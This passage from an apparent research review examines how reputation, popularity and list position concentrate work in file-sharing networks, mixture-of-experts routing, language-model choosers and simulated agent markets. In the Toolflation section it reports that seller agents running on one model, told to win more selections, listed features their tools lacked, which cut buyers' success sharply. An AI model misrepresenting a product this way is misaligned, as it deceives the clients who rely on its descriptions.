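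The ap term protects the network against groups that vouch only for each other. If D and E joined and vouched only for each other, and none of the other three trusted them, their combined trust would shrink by a fifth each round toward zero. With a = 0, they would keep the trust they started with.

### Two ways to choose a source

Kamvar and colleagues tested whether the loop between trust and downloads would overload a few computers. They simulated 20 honest computers under two rules. One rule always picked the most trusted computer that had the file, which is like an extremely high feedback exponent γ. The other picked randomly among all the computers that had the file, with probabilities proportional to trust, which is like γ = 1.

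Under the first rule, the load became very uneven. Kamvar and colleagues concluded that the leading computer would eventually supply nearly every requested file that it had. A different computer took the lead in each run of the simulation, so early luck apparently mattered a great deal.

Under the proportional rule, the same computer supplied 8% of all downloads, compared with an equal share of 5%. The loads were close to those in a network that ignored trust and chose sources at random. The two rules were equally good at avoiding bad files in these measurements, so the extra concentration under the first rule brought no benefit.

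In the urn model with γ = 1, the leader of 20 equally good agents ends up with about 18% on average, so 8% is low. Possible reasons are that no computer had every file or was always online, that the proportional rule reserved some downloads for computers without any trust, and that the test lasted only 20 rounds of queries. The test is good evidence that picking the top score every time is risky, but weaker evidence that proportional allocation stays balanced for years.

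### A fixed chance for newcomers

New computers start with a trust value of 0, so under purely proportional choice they would never be chosen and could not earn trust. The proportional rule therefore reserves a 10% chance for the group of available computers with zero trust. Computers with low but nonzero trust get no guaranteed minimum share.

The drawback is that computers known to send fakes can also have zero trust, so the reserved 10% can go to them too. Kamvar and colleagues chose 10% from experience and did not measure how many bad downloads it caused, but their other simulations suggest an upper limit. With malicious computers in the network, about 10% of downloads were bad. Without them, the figure was still 5%, because honest users sometimes mislabel files or share broken ones. Malicious computers therefore added about five percentage points in total, including any bad downloads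 through the reserved 10%. Kamvar and colleagues attribute most of the bad downloads to honest computers, some of which passed on fakes that their owners had not deleted. By comparison, when 40% of the computers were malicious and the network did not use trust scores, about 87% of downloads were bad.

Fake accounts, or Sybil identities, are a bigger problem for this rule. If ten honest newcomers share the reserved downloads with 1,000 fake accounts, the ten together get only about 0.1% of all downloads. The guarantee then mostly benefits the attacker, who can replace each account after it has sent a bad file. Kamvar and colleagues suggest requiring anyone who opens an account to first solve a puzzle that computers cannot solve. That would not help on a platform for AI agents, where the honest newcomers are programs too. A deposit might work, though it would favour richer operators.

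Trusted computers also had more influence over other computers' scores. In one simulated attack, some malicious computers sent good files to earn trust, then used it to vouch for others that sent only fakes. The attackers needed about 400 good uploads to get 5,000 bad files downloaded, compared with more than 1,000 when every attacker mixed good and bad files.

### Can reputation make outcomes fairer?

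Reputation can also reduce inequality if it stops cheats from taking resources from honest participants. *Fairness Emergence in Reputation Systems* (Wierzbicki and Nielek, 2011) tested whether a successful reputation system makes the distribution of resources fairer even if nobody designed it to.

Researchers simulated internet auctions in two stages. The first used a fixed population of agents. In the second, agents came and went according to activity records from a large Polish auction site. Fairness emerged under certain conditions, even when some agents behaved maliciously and before the system had settled. A better reputation system strengthened the effect. The more realistic second stage only partly supported the hypothesis that fairness emerges.

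One condition is that the agents are "similar", meaning equally entitled to good outcomes. If some contribute more than others, it is common to divide each agent's outcome by its contribution before comparing the results. An agent that did 70% of the jobs and got 70% of the money would then count as fairly treated, regardless of how it got the jobs. So a market can be fair in this sense and still be highly concentrated.

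Wierzbicki and Nielek's main measure also does not track concentration. They rank agents from worst to best outcome, plot the running total and take the area under the curve. For two agents with outcomes of 4 and 6, the area is 9. If the outcomes change to 3 and 10, the area rises to 9.5, even though the poorer agent is worse off and the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, rises from 0.10 to 0.27. Wierzbicki and Nielek prefer the area because the Gini coefficient can rise when one agent gains and nobody loses, but they warn that a larger area does not always mean a fairer distribution.

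Their result is compatible with the EigenTrust simulation, because a reputation system can protect honest agents from cheats and still give most of the work to one honest agent.

### Routing inside neural networks

Many large language models are mixture-of-experts models, in which some layers contain many small sub-networks called experts. For each token (a word or part of a word), a component called the router, or gating network, scores the experts and picks the few with the highest scores. This saves computation because the model does not run the other experts for that token.

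Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) found in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* that the router tended to settle on the same few experts. Training adjusts the experts that processed a token, so the favoured ones improve faster. The router, which is trained at the same time, learns to score these experts higher and sends them more tokens. The other experts remain poor because they get so little training. Researchers now call this routing collapse (*Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, 2026).

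Unlike a song in Music Lab, a favoured expert really does become better, so late in training its lead would look like merit.

To counter the loop, Shazeer and colleagues added a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

penalty = w × (standard deviation of importance / mean importance)²

An expert's importance is the total weight that the router gives it over a batch of training examples. The strength of the penalty is set by w. If four experts have importances of 70, 10, 10 and 10, the squared ratio is 1.08, and if all four are equal, it is 0. The squared ratio equals the number of experts times the Herfindahl index, minus 1, so training directly penalises a standard measure of concentration. A second penalty does the same for the estimated number of examples each expert receives, because an expert could receive many examples with small weights.

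They then trained models that differed only in penalty strength. Each had 256 experts and used four per token. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Strength of each penalty | Busiest expert's load, as a multiple of the average | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.80 | 39.8 |
| 0.01 | 1.37 | 35.7 |
| 0.1 | 1.14 | 35.6 |
| 1 | 1.07 | 35.7 |

Without a penalty, the busiest expert processed about 28% of all tokens, compared with an average of 1.6% per expert. The load was as concentrated as if about 25 experts had shared it equally and the rest had done nothing (the 28% and the 25 are original calculations from the reported figures). The model also predicted text about as badly as a balanced model with 32 experts, which had a perplexity of 39.7, so most of the extra experts were wasted.

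This is some of the clearest evidence that the loop can harm the whole system as well as those it leaves out. In the bandit models, sending nearly all the work to the best agent is efficient because each agent's ability is fixed. Here ability depended on practice, and the system lost more from what the other experts didn't learn than it gained from relying on the experts the router chose early.

### How current models balance the load

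*Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) notes that a penalty that is too strong can also interfere with the main task when equal loads conflict with specialisation. The hardware runs best when all experts are equally busy, but *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the model may need some experts more than others.

Many recent models therefore mainly use a different method, which gives each expert an adjustable handicap that the router adds to the expert's ordinary score when it chooses. After each batch, the training program slightly lowers the handicap of every expert that received more tokens than average and raises that of every expert that received fewer. Suppose two experts score 0.60 and 0.55 for a certain kind of token, and the program moves each handicap by 0.001 per batch. If the first expert is always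 overloaded and the second always underloaded, the second overtakes the first after 26 batches.

In the version that *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes, the handicap affects only which experts the router picks. The model still weights their output by the ordinary scores. An agent platform could similarly adjust who gets offered a job without changing the published reputation scores.

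*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a leading Chinese open-weight model that uses the handicap method plus a small penalty for extreme imbalance within a single text. Its first few mixture-of-experts layers assign each token to experts by a fixed formula instead of learned scores, so an expert's past success cannot bring it more work in those layers.

Moonshot, another Chinese company, used even more experts. Its model Kimi K3 uses 16 of 896 for each token, according to *Kimi K3* (2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis lists "Quantile Balancing" among the model's techniques. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a commentary, explains that a penalty is very hard to tune with so many experts, so Moonshot calculates the adjustment to each expert's score from the distribution of that expert's scores across tokens. This shows roughly how large an adjustment would give each expert an equal share,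 about 1.8% of the tokens, without a long series of small steps.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that even with these methods, routing can become unstable in large models, particularly late in training. The model's developers suspected that changing handicaps by a constant amount did harm once the loads had mostly settled, and routing became much more stable when they gradually shrank the changes. A platform that kept correcting its allocation by a fixed amount might likewise push agents back and forth around an equal share.

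### Experts are not independent agents

Experts have no aims, and one designer controls all of them. When the router sends an expert fewer tokens, the expert cannot open a second account, lower its price or leave. The operator of a popular AI agent could do all three if a platform handicapped it for being popular. The file-sharing simulations are closer to an agent platform in this respect because they include attackers, though these follow fixed scripts.

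The designer of a neural network also cares only about how well the whole model works, and can easily give idle experts practice, since they usually have the same structure and could learn much the same things. On an agent platform, a client pays for each practice job, and some agents run on models too weak to catch up however much work they get. Many agents also do not learn from their jobs, so the expert loop applies to them only if the operator spends the earnings on improvements.

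## Experiments with groups of language models

In the file-sharing and routing tests, a fixed formula determined the winners. On a platform for AI agents, the client may be a language model that reads scores, rankings and descriptions before choosing an agent. How much the work concentrates in a few agents then depends partly on how such models react to signs of popularity. Researchers can test this on a larger scale than with people, because they can create thousands of model clients and rerun the same market many times.

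### Music Lab with language models

Hashemi and colleagues reran Music Lab, the song-download experiment, with 13 language models. They used an AI music tool to create 48 new songs, so that no model's training data could include information about their popularity. The models were given only titles and lyrics. Each agent was a fresh run of one model with an invented age, gender, country and taste in music. It saw all 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one.

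For each model there were 17 separate worlds, all starting with zero recommendations:

- In one independent world, 1,440 agents saw the titles in random order and without counts.
- In eight worlds with weak influence, 720 agents each also saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song. The order was still random.
- In eight worlds with strong influence, 720 agents each saw the counts and a list sorted by them.

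That makes 168,480 agents in total. No world mixed different models.

A song's share of recommendations in the independent world served as its appeal. To measure how far an influence world departed from this, Hashemi and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is song i's share in the influence world and qᵢ is its share in the independent world. D is 0 when the two sets of shares are identical.

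Every model diverged from its independent choices when it saw the counts. On average, the divergence (D) was about nine times the human level under weak influence and four times under strong influence. These ratios overstate the difference, because D grows faster than the shift in shares. If an even split between two songs becomes 60 to 40, D is 0.02. If D is nine times as large, the split is about 79 to 21, which is roughly three times the shift (an original calculation).

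Recommendations also became more unequal. The average Gini coefficient was 0.45 in the independent worlds, 0.71 under weak influence and 0.79 under strong influence, where it rose in all 13 models. The coefficient would be 0.79 if 10 of the 48 songs shared all the recommendations equally, and 0.92 if all agents recommended the same four songs.

The independent figure of 0.45 is high compared with 0.19 for people who saw no counts. Copies of one model seem to favor many of the same songs, even with different personas. If many clients on a platform use the same model, an agent that the model happens to favor could win a lot of work without any feedback loop.

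The increases are easier to compare than the levels because the starting points differ so much. Among people, the Gini rose by 0.15 under weak influence and 0.31 under strong influence. In the eight models that answer directly, it rose more, by 0.34 and 0.44. In the five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, it rose by only 0.13 and 0.19. So although the models usually strayed further than people did from their own independent judgment, not all of them concentrated their choices more.

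### Early choices and later corrections

Hashemi and colleagues then compared how well a song's appeal and its share among the first 30 agents in the same world predicted its success. The table gives the correlations under strong influence for people and six of the models. The capability score is a composite of many benchmarks.

| Choosers | Capability score | Appeal and popularity | First 30 and later choosers |
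|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 21 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

The first 30 agents' choices were the better predictor in all 13 models under strong influence, and in all but GPT-5 under weak influence. The gap between the last two columns is better evidence of herding than a high correlation between early and later choices, which can arise because both groups of agents share the same tastes. The gap is very small for Gemini 3 Flash and very large for Gemma 3 4B, whose later agents reproduced the early ranking almost perfectly even though that ranking had little to do with appeal.

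People's later downloads had usually moved back towards the better songs. The models' downloads did this much less reliably. Under strong influence, the average change was close to zero, with some worlds moving towards appeal and others away from it. Each world ended after 720 agents, so a slower correction is possible.

More capable models herded less. The rank correlation between capability score and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the weak-influence result fell just short of statistical significance. Stronger models have appeared since, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the averages over all 13 models probably overstate how much the newest ones would herd on a task this simple. Still, the 13 models differ in many ways besides capability. Hashemi and colleagues warn that harder tasks, or agents that can put pressure on each other,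 might make herding worse again.

The comparison with people is rough because the tasks differed. People listened to music instead of reading lyrics, downloaded songs instead of recommending them, and chose how many to try. When the counts appeared without sorting, people saw a grid and the models saw a list.

People also favoured the top of a list even when it was in random order, whereas most of the models picked about equally from all positions. Sorting by popularity may therefore have affected people partly through position alone, while the counts seem to have mattered more for the models. Sorting raised the models' average divergence by about 65%, so a platform that shuffled its list but still showed the counts would remove only about two-fifths of that divergence. Letting each agent read 12 songs instead of four cut the average divergence under strong influence by a similar amount,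 from 1.19 to 0.75.

### When popularity is the only information

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, tested what models do with almost no information except popularity, whereas the agents in the song experiment could also judge titles and lyrics. The researchers grew networks of up to 1,500 members, adding one newcomer at a time. A language model chose each newcomer's first connections from a random sample of 10 or 50 members. In the basic version, the model saw only how many connections each sampled member had.

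All four models came close to always picking the best-connected members in the sample. In the urn model, this resembles a feedback exponent far above that of proportional choice. When the list also gave a trait such as age or political orientation, the models weighed similarity against popularity, and their preference for well-connected members weakened. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert note that without such traits, the models may have relied on popularity because it was the only information they had. All four were small or older models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku.

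The random samples limit concentration. If every newcomer who sees the leader connects to it, samples of 50 leave the leader connected to only about 14% of a network of 1,500, because most newcomers never see it (an original calculation). If they all saw the full list, the leader would be connected to nearly everyone. A platform could similarly show each client a random selection of qualified agents. This would hold down the leader's share even if clients always chose the most popular agent they saw, but many clients would never see the best agent.

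### Which agents become central

In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) let agents decide how much to communicate with each other. They call prominence capability-aligned when stronger agents become central, and capability-misaligned, or a glass-ceiling effect, when weaker or equally capable agents do.

Each network starts with two agents of each of two types and grows for 100 steps. A new agent joins in half of the steps, on average. Every agent holds one piece of the evidence needed to answer a question, so it has a reason to consult others. At each step, a program draws three pairs of agents. In each pair, one agent writes a paragraph to persuade the other to work with it. The other then decides how many extra rounds and how much message length and reasoning effort to grant it. The program scales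 these amounts so that every step adds the same total.

Stronger models usually gained more influence than weaker ones from the same family, for example GPT-4.1 compared with GPT-4.1 mini. Assigned roles could reverse this. "Explainers" generally became more influential than "Verifiers", and "Proponents" more than "Opponents", even when the more influential role ran on the weaker of two Gemini models. Influence here means the communication a type of agent sends divided by what it receives, so it is a poor measure of that type's share of all communication.

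Zhang and Krishnamurthy's set-up builds in much of the preferential attachment that they present as emerging from the agents' own decisions. The more communication a type of agent already has, the more likely the program is to draw that type. They acknowledge this and justify it by the limited visibility in real networks.

The agents could not favour partners for being popular, because the receiving agent's prompt gives the sender's role, model, evidence, pitch and request, but not its prominence. The rich-get-richer part of the process therefore comes from the program, and the agents add a preference for certain roles, models and pitches. The paper's comparison with a purely random network cannot separate these contributions. A better control would keep the same program but have the agents grant random amounts.

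### One equilibrium instead of a monopoly

The paper also proves that each type's share of the communication converges to a single stable level, whatever happened early on. The proof assumes that the expected next step depends only on the current shares, and that the process pulls the shares towards the same point from any starting position.

Here early luck has no effect on the long-run split between the types, whereas in the urn model with an exponent above 1 it decides who ends up with nearly everything.

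The experiment's settings help to explain why. If agents treat both types alike, a type with a share s of the incoming communication gets, on average, 0.6s + 0.2 of what the next step adds (an original calculation from the published settings). A platform would follow the same formula if it gave each of two agents 20% of its jobs and divided the other 60% in proportion to their scores. A type with 90% of the communication would get 74% of what the next step adds, so its share would drift back towards half. When agents prefer one type, the balance point moves away from half, but there is still only one balance point under the paper's assumptions.

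The result also concerns types of agent, not individual agents. After drawing a type, the program picks an agent of that type at random, so a popular Explainer is no more likely to be picked than an unpopular one. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a few individual agents would come to dominate.

### Does it help to have central agents?

The effect on accuracy depended on which agents were central. Zhang and Krishnamurthy froze finished networks, let the agents exchange information for five more rounds, and averaged the results over 50 questions. Correct answers spread when reliable agents were central, and false claims spread when unreliable ones were. All the agents in this test ran on the same model, so the difference in reliability presumably came from their roles.

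They then weakened the messages that the favoured type sent to the other type. This raised the share of correct answers when prominence was misaligned with reliability, though they describe the gain as modest. Accuracy gradually fell when the two were aligned.

They conclude from this that designers should strengthen preferential attachment where it favours reliable agents. However, the test only weakened the favoured type's advantage, so it does not show that a stronger advantage would improve accuracy further. The test also left the program's rule for drawing pairs unchanged. The finding is therefore better evidence about which agents' messages should have more influence than about how strongly a platform should reward past success.

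### First offers and first places

The order in which offers arrive can also matter in a market. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents search for restaurants or contractors, ask them questions, receive offers and pay. The agents accepted the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time. Bansal and colleagues reported that responding first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, but in one case the advantage was only 4.5-fold, with GPT-4.1 choosing the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

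Position in the search results affected the leading models' choices much less. Given three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often. Qwen3-4B, a small model, picked the one listed third in more than half of the trials.

A preference for first offers concentrates work only if the same business usually responds first. If response times vary at random, the work is spread across businesses, but an operator that can buy faster hardware could win most of the jobs it bids for, whatever its reputation. A platform could remove the advantage of speed by collecting offers for a fixed time and then showing them together in random order.

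The models in that test are now old, and the newer studies below vary the order of a list, not the timing of offers, so it is unclear whether current models still accept the first offer.

In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between hotels and repeated each with the order changed. Five small or older models picked the hotel listed first 88% to 100% of the time, so whoever sets the order largely determines which hotels they book. The other 23 responded to the hotels themselves, although some still favoured one position. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of AI shopping agents, reports a strong bias towards early options.

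More capable models chose more consistently in Kireyev's test, but they did not converge on the same hotels. For identical tasks, the average price per night ranged from $247 to $393 depending on the model. Work could therefore spread over more sellers if clients use different models, whereas a single popular model would steer it toward the same sellers.

Some sellers also had an advantage before the test began. Eleven of the 23 models preferred all five big hotel chains to comparable independent hotels, and seven still did after Kireyev accounted for location. The models may have learned these brands' reputations in training, though their choices alone are not enough to show that. If so, a platform could not remove the advantage by resetting its own scores.

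### Praise in descriptions

Sellers can also claim a good reputation in their own descriptions. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) showed two small models, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini, pairs of software tools and asked them to use one. Adding four kinds of praise to a tool's description raised the share of trials in which the models picked it by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. A single unsupported claim that the tool was popular among developers raised it by 18 and 16 points. Adding a verifiable specification raised nano's share by 28 points, less than the four kinds of praise together.

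Praise sometimes led the models to choose a tool that could not do the job. When a tool's numerical limit was too small for the task, nano chose it 16% of the time without praise and 51% with praise, while mini's rate rose from 0% to 21%. Praise never led either model to choose a tool that lacked the required region or language. Listing limits in separate fields and leaving out the sales text raised nano's rate of correct choices from 49% to 88%.

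List order had an even larger effect. When two tools had identical descriptions, both models picked the first one about 86% of the time. In an exploratory test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first tool in only 21% of trials. A platform therefore can't correct for position by assuming that every model favours the top of the list, but it can randomise the order.

Favorable claims can help a newcomer compete with an established name. *Incumbent Advantage (2026)* describes a test of a made-up brand against a real one with identical specifications. When the new brand's text cited evidence such as clinical trials or satisfied customers, it broke the real brand's hold on the recommendations 50% to 73% of the time. Sales pressure, such as a warning that stock was low, worked only about 10% to 13% of the time. The models had no evidence that the new brand was better, so a dishonest newcomer could use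 the same method.

### When all descriptions look alike

Even strong recent models can resort to choosing by list position if the descriptions stop being informative. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) set up two markets, each with ten real tools that collect data from Amazon or Instagram. Each tool had a seller agent, which could rewrite the tool's description every round after seeing all the current descriptions and how often buyers had chosen each tool. The buyers, which ran on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, saw only the descriptions. Tang and colleagues had already run every tool on every target, so they knew which choices would have succeeded.

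The seller agents' only instruction was to get their tools chosen more often. With four of the five models that played the sellers, descriptions became somewhat exaggerated, but buyers succeeded about as often as before. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the sellers copied the wording of the most popular tools and listed features their tools lacked, until the descriptions looked much the same. The buyers then chose by position. Their success rate fell from 89% to about 30% on Amazon, where random choice would have given 28%, and from 77% to 40% on Instagram.

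In this market, choosing by position did not favour the leader, because the list was shuffled for every question. Tools that could answer almost nothing got between a quarter and two-fifths of the choices, so a more even division of work was a sign that the market was failing. If the platform had sorted the list by past use, the same habit would have sent much of the work to whichever tool was already ahead, regardless of quality.

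Tang and colleagues hid usage counts so that buyers could not choose by reputation. A trustworthy score might have helped buyers tell the tools apart after the descriptions converged. It is less clear that a raw usage count would have helped, because it could have preserved an early lead that a tool gained from an exaggerated description.

### Choosers without reinvestment

Across these experiments, language models relied most on popularity or position when they had little other information. In Wang's test, when two tools had identical descriptions, nano picked a tool 72 points more often if that tool came first. The gap was zero when only one tool covered the region or language that the task needed. Clear, checkable information about ability is therefore a promising way to weaken the loop, along with random order and hidden counts.

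But the experiments cover only the part of the loop in which a party is chosen more often because of its record or good position. The favoured party cannot reinvest its gains in any of them. The central agents in Zhang and Krishnamurthy's networks do not earn money to buy a better model, and the sellers in Toolflation can rewrite their descriptions but not improve their tools. Bansal and colleagues likewise describe their market as static, with no agent learning from earlier rounds.

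Reinvestment would make a leader harder to overtake. It could also make following the crowd less harmful, because a leader that spent its income on a better model would deserve more of its popularity.

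## Simulated markets in which language models hire and are hired

In a simulated job market, the work an agent gets in one round can change its reputation, skill or price in the next, an effect that the experiments with model clients mostly left out. Results from AI-Work, a simulated freelancing site, suggest that agents with the best reputations take a disproportionate share of the work when each can do many jobs at once. In a simulated freight market where every seller has limited capacity, buyers rush to one seller on the first day and then partly spread out again.

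### How AI-Work assigns jobs

Chiu and colleagues built AI-Work to resemble a site for freelancers. In each of 100 rounds, an agent either bids for up to five jobs, naming a price for each, or skips the round to train a skill. The platform scores every bid:

score = q^0.6 / x^0.4

Here q is the agent's reputation in the skill the job requires, from 0 to 1, and x is its price divided by the client's budget. An agent with a reputation of 0.6 has to bid 35% less than one with a reputation of 0.8 to get the same score, so a newcomer can make up for a short record by bidding less.

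The platform adds random noise to the bidders' scores and offers each job to the highest-scoring bidder first. In most of the experiments, the noise is so small that the best score nearly always wins. If two agents bid their clients' full budget and have reputations of 0.75 and 0.70, the first ranks higher about 91% of the time, compared with 52% under a proportional rule. Around these values, the platform's rule behaves like one with a feedback exponent of about 33. These figures are original calculations from the published formulas.

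If the score were based on volume, such a steep rule would quickly produce a monopoly. AI-Work instead uses the Beta formula with forgetting, and in the tests of concentration an agent's whole past carries the weight of at most about seven results.

By default, AI-Work also gives free training to an agent that bids and wins nothing. The training is in the skill the agent most wanted to use, and the platform publishes a test of the improved skill. Ten such rounds raise a skill from its starting level of 0.4 to about 0.79. An agent that wins a job has only a 10% chance of improving by the same step. Helping losing agents in this way weakens the cold start problem, so a platform without free training could well be more concentrated.

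Agents in AI-Work cannot spend their earnings on a better model or anything else, so the simulation tests how past work affects future work but not how wealth affects it.

### Capacity and the number of skills

The capacity parameter sets how many jobs one agent can do in a round. Chiu and colleagues varied it from 1 to 8 to represent an operator running several copies of the same agent. When the jobs needed few skills, raising capacity sharply increased the Gini coefficient, as the agents with the best reputations took a larger share of the work. The increase was much smaller when the jobs needed many different skills.

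They also varied the number of skills while letting agents do several jobs at once. The Gini coefficient fell from 0.70 with one skill to 0.24 with 64. The 100 agents acted at random and did not use language models, so the result comes from the platform's rules rather than the agents' strategies. Language models might look for neglected niches, which could spread the work further, or they might all pick the same ones.

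More skills help because AI-Work keeps a separate reputation for each. A strong record in translation does not help an agent win coding jobs, so different agents can lead in different skills. Chiu and colleagues recommend skill-specific scores for this reason, but they did not test a single overall score for comparison.

The overall Gini can also be low when each skill is monopolized by one agent. If 64 of the 100 agents each did all the work in a different skill, and every skill had the same number of jobs, the Gini would be only 0.36, but anyone who needed a translator would depend on a single agent.

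### How the language models did

In another experiment, eight language models and two simple fixed strategies competed in the same market. An equal share would have been 10%, and the two leaders earned about 15% each. The table shows some of the results, averaged over ten runs.

| Agent | Share of all earnings | Average reputation (out of 5) | Average winning price (% of budget) |
|---|---|---|---|
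| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.0% | 3.34 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 2.80 | 74 |
| GLM-4.5 | 13.0% | 3.06 | 78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 3.36 | 73 |
| Greedy (fixed strategy) | 5.2% | 3.33 | 80 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.7% | 2.68 | 86 |

These modest shares are weak evidence against concentration. About 13 jobs appeared per round and each agent could do three, so no agent could do more than about 23% of them. Averaging over runs also hides any run in which one agent did especially well.

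Reputation alone did not determine which agent earned the most. GPT-OSS-120B came first by bidding low, while the Greedy strategy had almost the same average reputation and earned about a third as much. GPT-5 came second with one of the lowest average reputations, but it specialised more than the other models, so its average across all skills is a poor measure of its reputation in the skill it was selling.

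Larger markets of language models were more unequal. Chiu and colleagues ran markets of 8 to 128 agents and told half of them to think about their own skills, their rivals and the long term. With four skills, the Gini coefficient was 0.50 for 8 agents, 0.55 for 32, and 0.66 for both 64 and 128. With 16 skills, it was lower, at 0.42 for 32 agents and 0.57 for 64.

The strategic instructions account for only a small part of this inequality. In the market with 64 agents and four skills, agents with those instructions earned 1.22 times as much as the others. If that had been the only difference, the Gini would have been about 0.05 instead of 0.66 (an original calculation). Most of the inequality was between agents with the same instructions, which is consistent with the idea that a steep rule can turn small or accidental differences into large ones.

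The evidence that larger markets are more concentrated is weaker. Correcting the Gini for group size would put both the 8-agent and the 32-agent market at about 0.57. Chiu and colleagues attribute the rise in the uncorrected Gini to fewer jobs per agent, but they also report keeping that ratio roughly constant. Each figure comes from only five runs.

### A freight market with limited capacity

*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulates a market in which language models do the hiring. The market has 50 shippers (firms with goods to send) and 20 carriers (trucking firms). Every day for 30 days, a language model acting for each shipper reads a list of carriers with their prices, ratings and sizes, and names its top three. The platform offers the load to the first choice, then to the second and third if the earlier ones are full.

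On the first day, as many as 38 of the 50 shippers (76%) made the same carrier their first choice. Reputation feedback could not have caused this, because the shippers had not yet made any choices to learn from. GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all favoured the same carrier when given the same set. In one market, that carrier was the cheapest of the highly reliable ones with a track record, so the models may have chosen it because it was a good offer.

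Most of these requests failed. An average load weighs 16 tons and no carrier could move more than 70 tons a day, so the favourite had room for about four of the 38 loads. Even the largest carrier could move only about 9% of an average day's freight, so no carrier could get most of the work, even if it received most of the requests.

Ezaki and colleagues measured concentration by the share of recent first choices that went to the top three carriers. With full lists and GPT as the shipper, that share fell from 79% on the first day to 42% in the last five days. Random choice would have given 18%.

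### What spread the demand

Shippers whose first choice was full had to use someone else, which gave less popular carriers work and reviews. Popular carriers also became more expensive. Each carrier changed its price daily by this rule:

new price = old price × [1 + 0.10 × (tons requested / daily capacity − 1)]

The simulation kept prices between a minimum just above cost and a fixed maximum. In one run, the favourite's price reached the maximum within 13 days, and its share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%.

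Carriers with few or no reviews benefited. One had a true reliability of 0.90 but a rating of 0.25, based on four early reviews. It carried 81 loads over the month, and its rating rose to 0.84. The cold-start problem that Pallais documented among human workers did not appear here.

The shippers bore much of the cost. The average price they paid per unit of freight rose from 0.53 to 0.96, and their surplus (the value of the service minus what they paid) fell by half.

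To separate the two effects, Ezaki and colleagues made prices respond more slowly by replacing the 0.10 in the formula with 0.05 or 0.02. The favourite's share fell more slowly but ended up about the same, and unrated carriers still got plenty of work. They concluded that work spread to other carriers because full carriers turned loads away, and that prices affected how quickly this happened.

That conclusion may understate the effect of prices. A carrier that has room for 70 tons and receives 37 average requests would still raise its price by about 15% after the first day, even at the slowest setting (an original calculation). A cleaner test would fix prices completely, or vary the carriers' capacity, which Ezaki and colleagues held constant.

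The newcomers also had an advantage that real newcomers often lack, because they were all in the market from the first day, when the favourite was overloaded. None entered later, after demand had spread out and established carriers had spare capacity.

### Longer lists, better ratings and spare capacity

Concentration depended on how many carriers each shipper could see. With GPT as the shipper, the top three carriers got 26% to 31% of first choices when lists had ten or fewer carriers, 40% with 15 and 43% with all 20. This seems to be mainly because each shorter list was a random selection, so many shippers never saw the favourite. It is not yet clear whether the threshold for higher concentration is about ten carriers or about half of those available.

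More accurate ratings made no detectable difference to concentration. The average top-three share was 46% when Ezaki and colleagues updated the ratings with new reviews, 43% when they froze them at the start and 46% when they replaced them with each carrier's true reliability. Since freezing the ratings did not noticeably reduce concentration, the feedback from work to ratings was probably not its main cause.

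Ratings might matter more in other markets. In this one, a carrier's reliability affects its reviews but not how well it delivers, so shippers lose nothing by ignoring the ratings. Ten runs per setting were also too few to detect differences much smaller than ten percentage points.

Showing how much room each carrier had left that day worked much better. It cut the top-three share from 46% to 29% and doubled the shippers' surplus, because they stopped sending loads to carriers that were already full. Neither a popularity score nor a fixed list order had a clear effect. The result for popularity contrasts with the strong herding that Hashemi and colleagues found, perhaps because the shippers also had information about prices and capacities.

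Mixing the three companies' models had no clear effect either, with a top-three share of 41% compared with 46% for GPT alone. The individual models did differ, however. With all 20 carriers on the list, the top-three share was 43% in the main GPT runs and 51% with Gemini, but no more than 31% with Claude. The mixture was close to the average of the three. Switching from GPT to Claude therefore reduced concentration by nearly as much as showing spare capacity did, although later versions of these models may behave differently.

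### If agents can be copied

The freight market protected newcomers mainly because its favourite carrier soon reached capacity. A popular AI agent might never do so, since its operator can run more copies. Together, the two simulations suggest that newcomers in a market for AI agents could have a harder time than the freight results imply. This is an inference, because AI-Work doesn't raise prices for busy agents, and Ezaki and colleagues never gave a carrier unlimited capacity.

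The freight market's price formula supports the inference. Suppose the favourite could move 10,000 tons a day and received requests to move 608. The formula would lower its price by about 9% a day until it was just above cost. The same formula that drove shippers away from the favourite would then attract even more of them.

AI-Work leaves out the cost of the computing power that each copy of an agent uses. This cost mainly sets a minimum price for each job, and it need not limit how much work the leader takes. If each job costs $1 in computing and pays $3, the ten-thousandth job is as profitable as the first.

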